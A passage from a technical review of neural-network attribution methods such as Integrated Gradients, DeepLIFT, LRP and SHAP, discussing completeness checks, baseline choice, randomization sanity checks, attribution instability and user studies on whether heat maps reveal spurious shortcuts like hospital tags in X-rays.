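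**An unintended baseline.** The standard preprocessing for ImageNet models subtracts the average colour, so a baseline of zero represents a greyish image. Black is about −2.1 in the red channel. A user who accepts Captum's default of zero may think she has chosen black. *Deep Model Explainability* gives the example of a credit model, where zero might represent a credit limit of zero, which is a bad sign rather than a neutral value. Completeness holds for each of these baselines because it only concerns the change from whichever baseline the user supplied.

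She could catch some of these mistakes without knowing how the attribution method works, by comparing the numbers with something outside the explanation software. If the hospital's system recorded a risk of 0.83 for a patient, the network should return 0.83 for the same X-ray when she computes the explanation. A different number would point to the wrong class, preprocessing or model version.

The table shows what the completeness check can detect when the library runs it correctly and the user looks at the result.

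| Error | Methods affected | Does the check catch it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonlinear operation treated as linear | DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP | usually |
| Too few steps | Integrated Gradients | usually, but errors can cancel |
| Dropout left on | both kinds | often, but it may pass by chance |
| Wrong output class | both kinds | no |
| Mismatched preprocessing | both kinds | no |
| Unintended baseline | any method with a baseline | no |
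| Credit given to the wrong features | both kinds | only if the total also changes |

The check therefore reliably catches the error specific to DeepLIFT, but it often misses several mistakes that users of either DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients can make. This weakens the case for Integrated Gradients somewhat, because a missing operation is more of a nuisance than a hidden danger if the library always checks the gap and displays a clear warning. But the practitioner still needs someone to repair the operation, whereas with Integrated Gradients she can usually just add steps.

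Wrong computations are harder to notice with other methods. Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad attributions don't have to add up to any particular total, so the user can't check them by summing. LRP attributions can differ from the expected total even when they are correct, as in the earlier examples, so the user can't tell from a gap alone whether a hook missed a layer or the rule is working as intended.

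### How large a gap matters

Rounding errors prevent the gap from being exactly zero, so a practitioner has to decide how large a gap signals a problem. On the count output, tangermeme's gaps were below 0.0000002 on a CPU but reached 0.00009 on a GPU. The attributions showed no systematic difference. The developer suspects that the GPU adds the numbers in a different order. Using higher-precision numbers reduced the gaps to less than a trillionth on both.

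The developer's rule of thumb is that a missing operation routinely produces gaps above 0.01, while rounding errors are usually 0.001 or less. In tangermeme's tutorial, deliberately disabling the ReLU rule in another DNA model produced gaps of 1.8 to 12.1. The tutorial also recommends comparing the gap with the size of the prediction. A gap of 0.0001 hardly matters for a prediction above 0.1, but a gap of 0.00001 is serious if the prediction is equally small. A user who is unsure can rerun a few examples on an ordinary processor. If the gap almost disappears, rounding probably caused it.

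### Why passing is not proof

Completeness fixes the total but not how the method divides it among the features. The earlier pair of equivalent networks had an output that rose from 0 to 1 as the input went from (0, 0) to (3, 1). All three of these attributions add up to 1:

- (1.5, −0.5), from Integrated Gradients on either network
- (2, −1), from DeepLIFT on the second network
- (0, 1), which no method produced

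The last one would lead a developer to believe that x₁ did nothing and x₂ raised the output, when in fact x₁ raised it and x₂ lowered it. The completeness gap is zero in each case, so the check can't distinguish a disagreement between reasonable methods from an outright mistake.

With more features, the check leaves even more room for error. An image can have more than 100,000 attributions, and completeness constrains only their sum. Someone could take the heat map of a different photograph, add the same small number to every value to make the total right, and pass the check.

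Users may hide a wrong computation without meaning to. In *IG & KernelShap do not add up to prediction?*, a forum user found that scores from both methods did not add up to the output of a complicated model. The user noted that the scores could be rescaled to fit and asked whether the baseline was wrong. Rescaling would remove the mismatch without fixing any bug behind it. If the correct attributions are (0.5, 0.5) and a bug produces (0.9, 0.3), dividing by their sum gives (0.75, 0.25). These add up to 1 but still give the first feature three times as much credit as the second. There may also have been no bug, because the sum of correct attributions differs from the prediction whenever the baseline output isn't zero.

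Plotting software can also introduce mistakes after the check. SHAP's developers fixed a wrong figure for models with several classes in March 2025. If the plotting code flips a heat map from left to right, the sum is still correct, but the highlight might move from the hospital tag to an empty corner.

A second library is a useful check only if its developers did not make the same assumptions. Before the missing operation was on their lists, tangermeme and Captum gave the same wrong attributions for the DNA profile, which is not surprising because tangermeme's developer based its DeepSHAP code on Captum's. Code written from scratch, like that of Adebayo and colleagues, would be a stronger check.

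## Whether a correct attribution answers the debugging question

Suppose the engineer has avoided all these mistakes, so her library computes Integrated Gradients exactly as defined, for the right class and on a correctly scaled X-ray. If the heat map is dark over the hospital tag, she could still be wrong to conclude that the network ignores the tag. The map shows how much each pixel contributed to the change in output from one particular baseline, and that doesn't always match how much the network relies on the pixel.

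### Pixels that match the baseline

Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average slope by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value. A pixel that matches the baseline therefore scores zero, however much the network relies on it. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero.

A model with two pixels shows the effect. Let 0 be black and 1 be white, and let

F(x₁, x₂) = (1 + x₁ − x₂) / 2

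The output is highest when x₁ is white and x₂ is black, and it depends equally on both. For the input (1, 0), the output is 1.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attribution for x₁ (white) | Attribution for x₂ (black) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black, (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| White, (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reversed image, (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The completeness check passes in every row, but a developer who used the black baseline would think x₂ didn't matter, and one who used the white baseline would think x₁ didn't.

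Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that most deep networks have a natural baseline. They advised developers to choose one that scores near zero and conveys no signal. A near-zero score is not enough because a photograph of a microscope could be altered very slightly to score zero for "elephant", and the attributions would then partly reflect the microscope. For images they suggested black or random noise, and for text a vector of zeros in place of each word. But the two requirements can conflict. In the example above, only the reversed image scores zero, and it contains as much signal as the original.

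*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that the problem affects real photographs. The attribution map for an image classifier's correct prediction of "killer whale" did not highlight the black parts of the whale. The paper also gives a medical example. If a patient's blood sugar is 0, which would be fatal, and the baseline is also 0, the method gives blood sugar no importance in the prediction that the patient is in danger. A score of zero would be reasonable if the baseline value meant that the feature was missing, but a blood sugar of 0 does not mean that.

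One of their demonstrations shows how this could hide a fault. They added a patch to the top left corner of pictures of handwritten digits, shaded by label from black for 0 to white for 9. They confirmed that the network relied heavily on the patch by removing it. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients would have to give the black patch an attribution of zero in every picture of a 0, so a developer who checked only those pictures would miss the fault.

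A black baseline probably wouldn't hide the engineer's tag on an ordinary X-ray, where metal appears white. It would hide the tag on the inverted images from Mount Sinai's emergency department, where metal would be black. Captum's default baseline, which is usually grey, would hide grey features instead.

### Other baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues compared four alternatives for images. One moves every pixel as far as possible from its actual value, like the reversed image in the table, but this still leaves a lot of information about the original. A blurred copy seems closer to missing information, but blurring hardly changes smooth regions, so they receive little credit. The other two use random noise, but some pixels will match the noise by chance.

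Averaging over many baselines reduces the effect of a pixel matching a baseline by chance. Expected Gradients uses training images as the baselines, so a pixel scores zero only if its contributions cancel or the network ignores it. The method needs more samples than Integrated Gradients before its attributions sum to the correct total.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines by removing the top-ranked pixels from 1,000 photographs and measuring how fast the network's score fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them, so the results depended partly on how the test represented a missing pixel. The researchers did not name a best baseline.

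Evidence also conflicts on whether averaging makes attributions more stable. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes another variant of Integrated Gradients, describes Expected Gradients as more stable in practice. But Murphy and Shrestha found the opposite on tables of bike rentals, house prices and wine quality. They made small random changes to each input and recorded the largest relative change in the attributions. On the bike data this was 38.4 for Expected Gradients and 6.4 for Integrated Gradients with an average baseline, and Expected Gradients also had the larger change on the other two tables. Some of the difference may be sampling noise, if each run draws new baselines.

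*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) views the choice of baseline more positively, because an explicit baseline makes clear what question the user is asking. It also warns that an average state may never occur. The average of a thousand knee X-rays, for example, is a blur unlike any patient's knee.

The engineer could isolate the tag's effect by using the same X-ray with the tag painted over as her baseline. Every pixel outside the tag would score zero, and the scores of the tag's pixels would add up to the difference the tag makes to the output. But she could get that total without an attribution method, by running the network on both pictures and subtracting.

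### What the newer proposals change

Changing the path is another way to reduce the influence of the baseline. On photographs, Murphy and Shrestha found that Integrated Gradients accumulates most of its attribution early in the path, while the input is still far from the photograph being explained. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) replaces the straight line with a path that introduces coarse structure before fine detail. The paper tests three methods with three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-18. Its measure, DiffID, is higher when restoring the top-ranked pixels raises the network's score and removing them lowers it.

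| Method | Zero image | Average colour | Blurred copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Switching the baseline from a zero image to a blurred one nearly doubled the score of plain Integrated Gradients. The spectral version's score varied least across baselines, though Guided Integrated Gradients did better than it with the average colour. A steady score does not prove that the maps stayed the same, since two quite different maps can score equally well.

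Murphy and Shrestha's Reveal-IG requires a choice of noise instead of a baseline image, and it is slower than Integrated Gradients. One attribution on a ResNet-50 takes about 1.1 seconds instead of 0.165, and on the bike data the slowdown is closer to a thousandfold. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), which reweights ordinary gradients, lists many earlier proposals, including ones that blur the input, avoid steep regions or optimize the baseline. Practitioners now have more options, but there is no agreed way to choose among them.

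### Whether the map depends on what the network learned

A better baseline doesn't help if the method makes little use of the network's weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed a heat map for a trained network, replaced the weights in its top layer (the one nearest the output) with random values, and computed the map again. They then randomized the next layer down, and so on until no learned weights remained. In a separate version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained. If the map stays the same throughout, it can't explain anything the network learned.

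They compared the maps by eye and with several measures, including rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The networks included an Inception v3 image classifier and smaller ones for digits and clothing. Two of the methods were Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from the gradients at the last convolutional layer, and Guided Grad-CAM, which adds detail by multiplying that map by the one from guided backpropagation.

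| Method | Effect of randomizing the weights |
| --- | --- |
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | the map changed |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | the map stayed almost the same |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | the signs changed, but the outline of the object remained |

For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation of the signed attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, the maps remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they randomized several blocks of layers. This is another consequence of multiplying by the input minus the baseline. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the background scores zero whatever the model's weights are, so the shape of the digit remains visible.

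In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels to over 95% accuracy on the training data. The networks memorized the labels and learned nothing useful about digits, but their Integrated Gradients maps still showed the digits clearly enough that an analyst might have accepted them. Plotting absolute values, as the TensorFlow tutorial does, makes this mistake more likely because it discards the signs, which responded most clearly to the weights.

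### Why some methods ignore the upper layers

Guided backpropagation's failure already had a partial explanation. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Nie and others had shown mathematically that under certain conditions the method partly reconstructs the input image, even in a network with random weights. In *When Explanations Lie* (2019), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found a different mechanism that affects many other modified backward passes, including the positive-only version of LRP.

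The positive-only rule divides each unit's relevance into non-negative shares and passes them to the layer below. Suppose every layer has two units, A and B. Unit A passes 70% of its relevance to the lower A and 30% to the lower B, while unit B passes 40% to the lower A and 60% to the lower B. For the class "cat", all the relevance starts at A, and for "dog" it all starts at B.

| Layers passed | Shares of A and B for "cat" | Shares of A and B for "dog" |
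| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70%, 30% | 40%, 60% |
| 2 | 61%, 39% | 52%, 48% |
| 5 | 57.2%, 42.8% | 57.0%, 43.0% |

After five layers the two explanations are nearly identical, so the class the user asked about barely affects the result. Real layers are much larger and have different shares, but Sixt and colleagues proved that under fairly general conditions, a long product of such non-negative steps converges to one fixed pattern. The upper layers can only rescale that pattern. On a VGG-16, positive-only LRP gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

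They tested 200 images on each of several networks, including ResNet-50, the engineer's architecture. Every modified method they analysed converged in this way except DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When they removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that they had found the cause. Ordinary gradients, which can be negative, don't have the problem, and neither does the basic LRP rule where it equals gradient times input. Versions of LRP that give enough weight to negative contributions also avoid it, but their maps are noisy.

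This seems to contradict the grid tests by Rao and colleagues, in which LRP was best at highlighting the right photograph. One possible explanation is that convolutional layers mix distant parts of an image slowly, so a map can still show where the evidence was after losing information about what kind of evidence it was. The best LRP settings in those tests also kept some influence from negative contributions.

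The engineer could check for the problem herself by requesting signed maps for two classes, such as "mild" and "severe". If the scores differ a lot but the maps are nearly identical, the maps can't explain why the network scored one class higher.

### Objections to the randomization test

Later work partly confirmed the 2018 results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT and methods with unmodified gradients responded to randomization. With Integrated Gradients on an Inception network, the rank correlation was near zero after randomizing only the last layer.

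*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the data. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object. The paper used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. This test gave no reason to prefer one method over the other.

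These findings are compatible. The lower layers of a network trained on shapes may already discard the digit, so guided backpropagation can highlight the right object even if its map doesn't depend on the upper layers. It might therefore find a hospital tag, but it could not reliably show whether the tag raised or lowered the score for a particular diagnosis, because the upper layers determine that. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly interprets these maps as representing the input information used in a decision, not as scores for the inputs. It also notes that such methods have detected spurious correlations.

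Sturmfels and colleagues gave a counterexample to the randomization test. They scattered noise across pictures of digits and let its brightness encode the label. A network with over 99% accuracy then had Expected Gradients maps that looked just like those of a random network, because the useful signal was spread over the whole picture. They acknowledge that they built the data for this purpose, but the example shows that similar maps don't prove a method is bad. Maps that stay the same after randomization on many ordinary images are still a strong warning.

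Passing proves even less. A program that used the network's weights to generate random dots would pass, since new weights would produce new dots.

### When methods disagree

A practitioner who distrusts one map may compute another, and the two will often conflict. In the comparison by Krishna and others that Sarpong and Commey cite, the median rank correlation was below 0.5. For a credit model with five features, if one method ranks them income, debt, age, savings, postcode and another ranks them age, debt, income, postcode, savings, the correlation is 0.5, and the methods disagree about both the most important feature and the least important one.

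Practitioners have little to help them choose between conflicting maps. Convenience guided many respondents to Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, but it doesn't show which map is right. Benchmarks don't settle the choice either, because the best method depends on the measure. In Murphy and Shrestha's tests on a ResNet-50, Reveal-IG best identified pixels that supported the class, Integrated Decision Gradients placed the most positive attribution on the object, and Blur-IG narrowly did best when they ignored the attributions' signs.

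Two methods sometimes disagree for harmless reasons. They may use different baselines, or one may report slopes and the other contributions. Rao and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM usually explains only the part of the network above its last convolutional layer, whereas Integrated Gradients usually explains all of it. When they applied the methods at the same layer, some of the apparent performance differences almost disappeared. A practitioner should compare maps for the same output, baseline and layer before concluding that either is wrong.

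Agreement between attribution methods can also mislead. When a ReLU network has no biases and the baseline is zero, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, the basic LRP rule and Integrated Gradients all give the same result as gradient times input. Integrated Gradients does so because the network's gradient is constant along the straight line from zero to the input. Matching maps from these four methods would then repeat the same calculation, and all of them would give zero to a pixel with the baseline value.

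Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms the user prefers. That is fair when two methods divide the credit for min(x₁, x₂) differently. But the engineer wants to know whether the diagnosis changes when she covers the tag, and the answer to that doesn't depend on which axioms she prefers.

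### Small changes to the input

The same method can also produce very different attributions for two nearly identical inputs. Take min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0). The output is 1 at both (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1). Integrated Gradients attributes all of it to x₁ at the first point, because x₁ is the smaller number along the whole path, and all of it to x₂ at the second.

Researchers have also produced such changes on purpose by searching for a tiny alteration that greatly changes the heat map but not the predicted class. According to Sarpong and Commey, such manipulation can produce arbitrary maps while barely affecting the prediction. Most of this research concerns gradient-based methods, as Lin, Covert and Lee note in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, but methods that remove features also need testing.

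An attribution map might be unstable because the method is flawed or because the map correctly reflects an unstable network. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that earlier tests did not distinguish these causes. When they added random noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to an image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. The copies looked alike to a person, but the network classified them differently, so a good explanation should have changed too.

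One proposed method compares attributions only between inputs that are close together and receive similar scores for the predicted class. To find such inputs, it trains a small image generator for each picture, which takes about three minutes for a chest X-ray. The robustness score is the average distance between the attributions for the original image and those for the generated images.

Kiourti and colleagues tested a new measure of sensitivity on digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, each with a well-trained and a badly trained network. The X-ray networks had accuracies of 94.5% and 76.5%. An older measure ranked guided backpropagation third for the good network and last for the bad one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks, which the researchers take as evidence that it reflects the method and not the network.

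The idea is sensible, but the measure doesn't fully separate the two. One X-ray can get its score because of the tag and another can get the same score because of joint damage, and a good method should then give different maps. The definition of a similar score was also loose. It allowed the class's raw score to differ by up to 5, and a fall of 5 with the other scores unchanged divides the odds of that class by about 148.

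Stability also isn't enough to make a map useful, since a method that returned the same picture for every input would be perfectly stable. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method in these experiments but had the lowest fidelity, which measures how well attributions predict the effect of removing features. Integrated Gradients had higher fidelity and lower robustness. A practitioner who picks the most stable map might therefore pick one that gives little information about the network.

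### Which choices a default can make

Library developers could safely make some decisions for the user. Software can add steps until the completeness gap is small, display signed values, and show the chosen class next to the map. It could also randomize the top layer and warn the user if the map barely changes. None of these requires the user to understand the backward pass.

The baseline is a harder problem, but a library could do better than silently using zero. For images, it could compute one map with a black baseline and one with a white baseline. No pixel can match both, so each map can score the pixels that the other automatically scores zero, though this takes twice the computation. Documentation could also state that a feature equal to its baseline value always scores zero. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that report attributions, but a list of assumptions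 is useful only to someone who can judge whether they suit the case.

No library can determine which blood sugar level counts as neutral in a table of medical measurements. A physician could choose one without being able to read the code, so the choice requires medical knowledge rather than implementation expertise. With images, even a specialist may have no good answer. A radiologist asked for a knee X-ray with no evidence for or against arthritis might reply that no such picture exists.

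## Whether people find faults with attributions

People have used attributions to find real faults, even though choosing a baseline is hard and attribution methods often disagree. The published cases show what it took to find those faults, and experiments with planted faults show how well ordinary users detect them.

### Faults found in practice

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues described finding a fault by applying Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. The network receives features for each atom and for each pair of atoms, including the type of bond between them. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. This was surprising because an atom's neighbours should affect how the network treats it. They examined the architecture and found that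 it did not fully combine the atom features with the pair features, so any two atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically.

They do not mention suspecting anything beforehand, so this seems to have been a genuine discovery. The clue was also unusual. Several scores were equal, but none was suspiciously high, so someone who only looked for bright spots could have missed it. A practitioner with some chemistry might have noticed it, but tracing the cause meant reading the network's design, and the people who did that had invented the attribution method.

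The same paper gives a weaker example, from a network that classifies questions by the kind of answer they need. The word "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question. Sundararajan and colleagues called this an undesirable correlation but did not report testing it, for example by replacing the name and running the network again.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) report a better-known case in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language. The researchers, several of whom had helped to develop LRP, wanted to know whether image classifiers were succeeding in a similar way. They computed heat maps for many images, grouped them by similarity and looked for odd groups. They found that one classifier recognized horses partly from a tag that appeared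 on many of the horse photographs. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer found the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a car, the classifier reported a horse.

The researchers were looking for shortcuts, but the grouping did not require them to guess which one they would find. That makes the grouping more useful to the engineer with the knee X-rays than a method that can only test a particular suspicion. However, the horse classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design that is not a deep network. Anders and colleagues later recreated the analysis to demonstrate their software. They advise trying several ways of arranging the heat maps, since the most useful one depends on the problem. They already knew what was wrong with the classifier, so the demonstration does not show that a newcomer would pick a helpful arrangement or recognize the odd group.

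The COVID-19 case gave more grounds for suspicion from the start. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, who worked in computer science and medical training programmes, examined systems that appeared to detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. Their paper, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, calls the way developers had collected the training data "a nearly ideal scenario" for learning shortcuts. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* lists the shortcuts they found as the markers for the left or right side of the body, other annotations and the borders of the images. According to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, the researchers used generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, as well as attributions. They also swapped the side markers between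 images, and they found that the systems failed in new hospitals.

DeGrave and colleagues concluded that developers of medical AI should use explanations routinely, because even a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. This is a good argument for looking at attributions as well as accuracy. But a sensible map doesn't prove that a model is sound. The lung segmentation paper also describes work by Bassi and Attux, whose LRP maps for COVID-19 highlighted areas that radiologists considered important, even though their experiments revealed a bias in the data.

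In the chemistry, horse and COVID-19 cases, researchers confirmed the faults without relying on the attributions, by reading the architecture, editing the images or testing the model on new data. They were also experts with time to follow up odd results. Published cases are a biased sample, because people rarely write papers about maps in which they noticed nothing. To learn how often attributions help, researchers have to plant faults and count how many people find them.

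### Data scientists with SHAP and additive models

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied data scientists at a large technology company. They interviewed six about common problems in their work, then built these problems into a dataset and a set of questions for 11 others, who included applied data scientists and machine learning researchers. The data came from the 1994 US census, and the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

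Six participants used a generalized additive model, the readable kind described earlier. The other five used SHAP scores for a model made of many decision trees. The two models were about equally accurate. Each participant received a tutorial, plots of the model's behaviour and a notebook for exploring the data. Kaur and colleagues counted a problem as found if a participant expressed any confusion or suspicion about it, or asked for more testing.

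| Problem | What the researchers did | Found by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing values | set age to 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | included education twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | sorted weekly hours into four broad groups | 3 of 11 |
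| Changes over time | asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too little evidence | asked for improvements based on 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

The last two rows make the results look better than they are. A data scientist can doubt a model from 1994 without looking at any plots, and the question almost prompts her to. For the four problems planted in the data itself, participants succeeded in 11 of 44 attempts, even though the scoring was generous and the questions directed them to the affected features.

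The missing values should have been easy to see, because they produced a spike in predicted income at exactly age 38. One participant noticed that 38 had the strongest positive influence, admitted not knowing why, and concluded that it "makes sense". Another ran a separate test on the data, got the same pattern as SHAP, and took this as confirmation that everything was fine. The two results matched because both came from the same corrupted data. Participants still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 on average, on a scale of 1 to 7.

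Some of this confidence came from the tools' reputation. One participant did not fully understand SHAP values but assumed that a popular tool must display them for a reason. Another reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". A practitioner who can't check the code has little besides reputation to judge a tool by, but a tool's popularity doesn't help them tell whether a spike at age 38 is a fault.

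Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with at least some machine learning experience, using the same data and models. They left the models unchanged but gave about half of the people nonsensical explanations, made by rearranging the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important.

People who saw the nonsensical explanations were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they paid some attention to the content. But they were no less confident in the explanations, no more likely to mention a suspicion and no less willing to deploy the model. Overall, about two thirds of respondents rated the models as more ready for deployment than not. The drop in confidence was also misplaced, since the fault was in the plots, not the model. A plotting bug of the kind discussed earlier could therefore make developers distrust a model without leading them to the bug.

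Few respondents knew what the plots displayed. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis on the plots for single predictions, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels. For the plots that summarize the whole model, 1.9% gave an accurate description.

Experience helped somewhat: people who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the models. They were also less confident that the models were reasonable, but the correlation was only −0.27, so experience explains about 7% of the variation in confidence. Kaur and colleagues nonetheless call this correlation strong. These analyses were exploratory, and individuals varied a lot. One respondent with two months of experience was worried by the spike in income in the late thirties, while another with four years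 saw no problems in a nonsensical explanation. Hiring someone more experienced is therefore not a dependable solution.

Users of the additive model read the plots more accurately and with less effort than SHAP users, and the nonsensical versions made them more doubtful of the model. This supports the sceptics' preference for readable models, although users of the additive model were just as willing to deploy it.

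The study had no group without a tool, so we can't tell whether SHAP and the additive model helped people find more problems than they would have found from the data alone. Also, neither model was a deep network. Reading scores for a dozen or so named features is probably easier than reading a heat map of an X-ray, so the results are not encouraging for images, but they are not conclusive.

### Heat maps and dog breeds

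In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps with 54 people recruited through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom had machine learning experience. Acting as quality testers, the participants judged several versions of a ResNet-50 that classified ten breeds of dog. Each question showed four dogs with the model's predictions and heat maps, and participants rated whether the model was ready to sell from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

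One version of the model was trained on pictures in which each dog breed had its own background. For example, beagles always appeared in a canyon and pugs on a highway. The table compares the ratings for this model with those for a normal one.

| Method | Normal model, median (mean) | Spurious model, median (mean) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
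| Integrated Gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

With the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, people's median rating fell from 4 to 2 for the faulty model. For every method, most participants said the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Adebayo and colleagues emphasize that ratings for this model varied widely and that some people still recommended it. That is a fair warning, but the drop in the median is substantial and should count in favour of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

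With Integrated Gradients, participants were lukewarm about the normal model and rated the faulty one slightly higher. This is a problem for the argument that even novices can apply the method, because running it correctly did not help these participants, most of whom were not novices, tell a good model from a bad one.

No group saw only the pictures and predictions. Someone who saw every pug on a highway could have become suspicious without a heat map. But people who saw the same sort of pictures with Integrated Gradients did not lower their ratings, so the backgrounds alone probably don't explain the results for the other methods.

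The accuracy of the maps does not easily explain the failure either. In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a small network to tell birds from dogs, with all the birds in front of a sky and all the dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The network was 97% accurate on pictures of the backgrounds alone, which confirmed that it relied on them. The researchers then compared each method's maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the background, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Integrated Gradients scored 0.70 and the plain gradient 0.62. By this measure, Integrated Gradients indicated the fault at least as well as the plain gradient, although people had judged a different network.

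### Mislabelled data

Wrong labels were harder to detect from the heat maps. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in the bird and dog data and retrained the network. For each mislabelled picture, they compared its heat map with the one from a network that had learned the correct label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so a person looking at the map would have been unlikely to notice the wrong label.

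In the experiment with people, participants rejected the model with bad labels, giving median ratings of 1 for the gradient, 2 for SmoothGrad and 1 for Integrated Gradients. (The paper's appendix gives a mean of 1.31 for SmoothGrad, which is impossible with a median of 2, so two of the methods may have been swapped somewhere. The rejection is clear either way.) But this model had learned from completely random labels, not from data with 10% errors, so many of its predictions were visibly wrong. Participants said they had relied on the predictions, and gave the same reason for rejecting a model whose last layer had random weights and a model shown breeds it had never learned.

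This strategy works for dogs because most people can tell a pug from a Great Pyrenees, but it would not work for the engineer, who can't tell whether an X-ray shows severe arthritis. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might use the maps more for a task they know less about. They might also have less information to judge the model by.

Another result suggests that judging maps by eye is also risky for unfamiliar inputs. The researchers computed heat maps for pictures of clothing, using one network trained on clothing and another trained on ordinary photographs. The two Integrated Gradients maps looked fairly similar, with an SSIM of 0.67, but the correlation between their rankings of pixel importance was about zero.

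Ranking training examples was more promising for finding wrong labels. The researchers ranked the training images by how strongly each one influenced the model's error on that same image. To find a mislabelled image, they had to check an average of 11% of the training set. They tried this on only 50 examples and cautioned that it needed more testing. The method also requires access to the training data, which the engineer may not have.

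### When nobody mentions the spurious signal

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues is closer to the engineer's situation because it tests whether explanations help people who do not know what to look for. The researchers used knee X-rays, pictures of dogs, and hand X-rays from which the model estimates bone age. They planted three signals: a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background. Each signal always accompanied one class in the training data, such as children before puberty.

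To confirm that a model relied on a signal, the researchers added the signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes. The model's score was the fraction of these images that switched to the signal's class, so 90 of 100 would give a score of 0.9. They called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

They then compared heat maps using SSIM, in four ways:

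- The **known-signal measure** compares the spurious model's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- The **cause-for-concern measure** compares the spurious and normal models' maps of images without the signal. A high value is bad, because a user who has only such images would see nothing unusual.
- The **false-alarm measure** compares the two models' maps of images with the signal. A high value is bad, because the normal model appears to rely on the signal too.
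- A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal model's map with the ideal map. Again, a high value is bad.

The table gives the results for the hospital tag.

| Task | Method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm, ideal map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bone age | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Bone age | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
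| Bone age | Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Bone age | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knee | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Knee | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Knee | Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Knee | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
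| Dogs | Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

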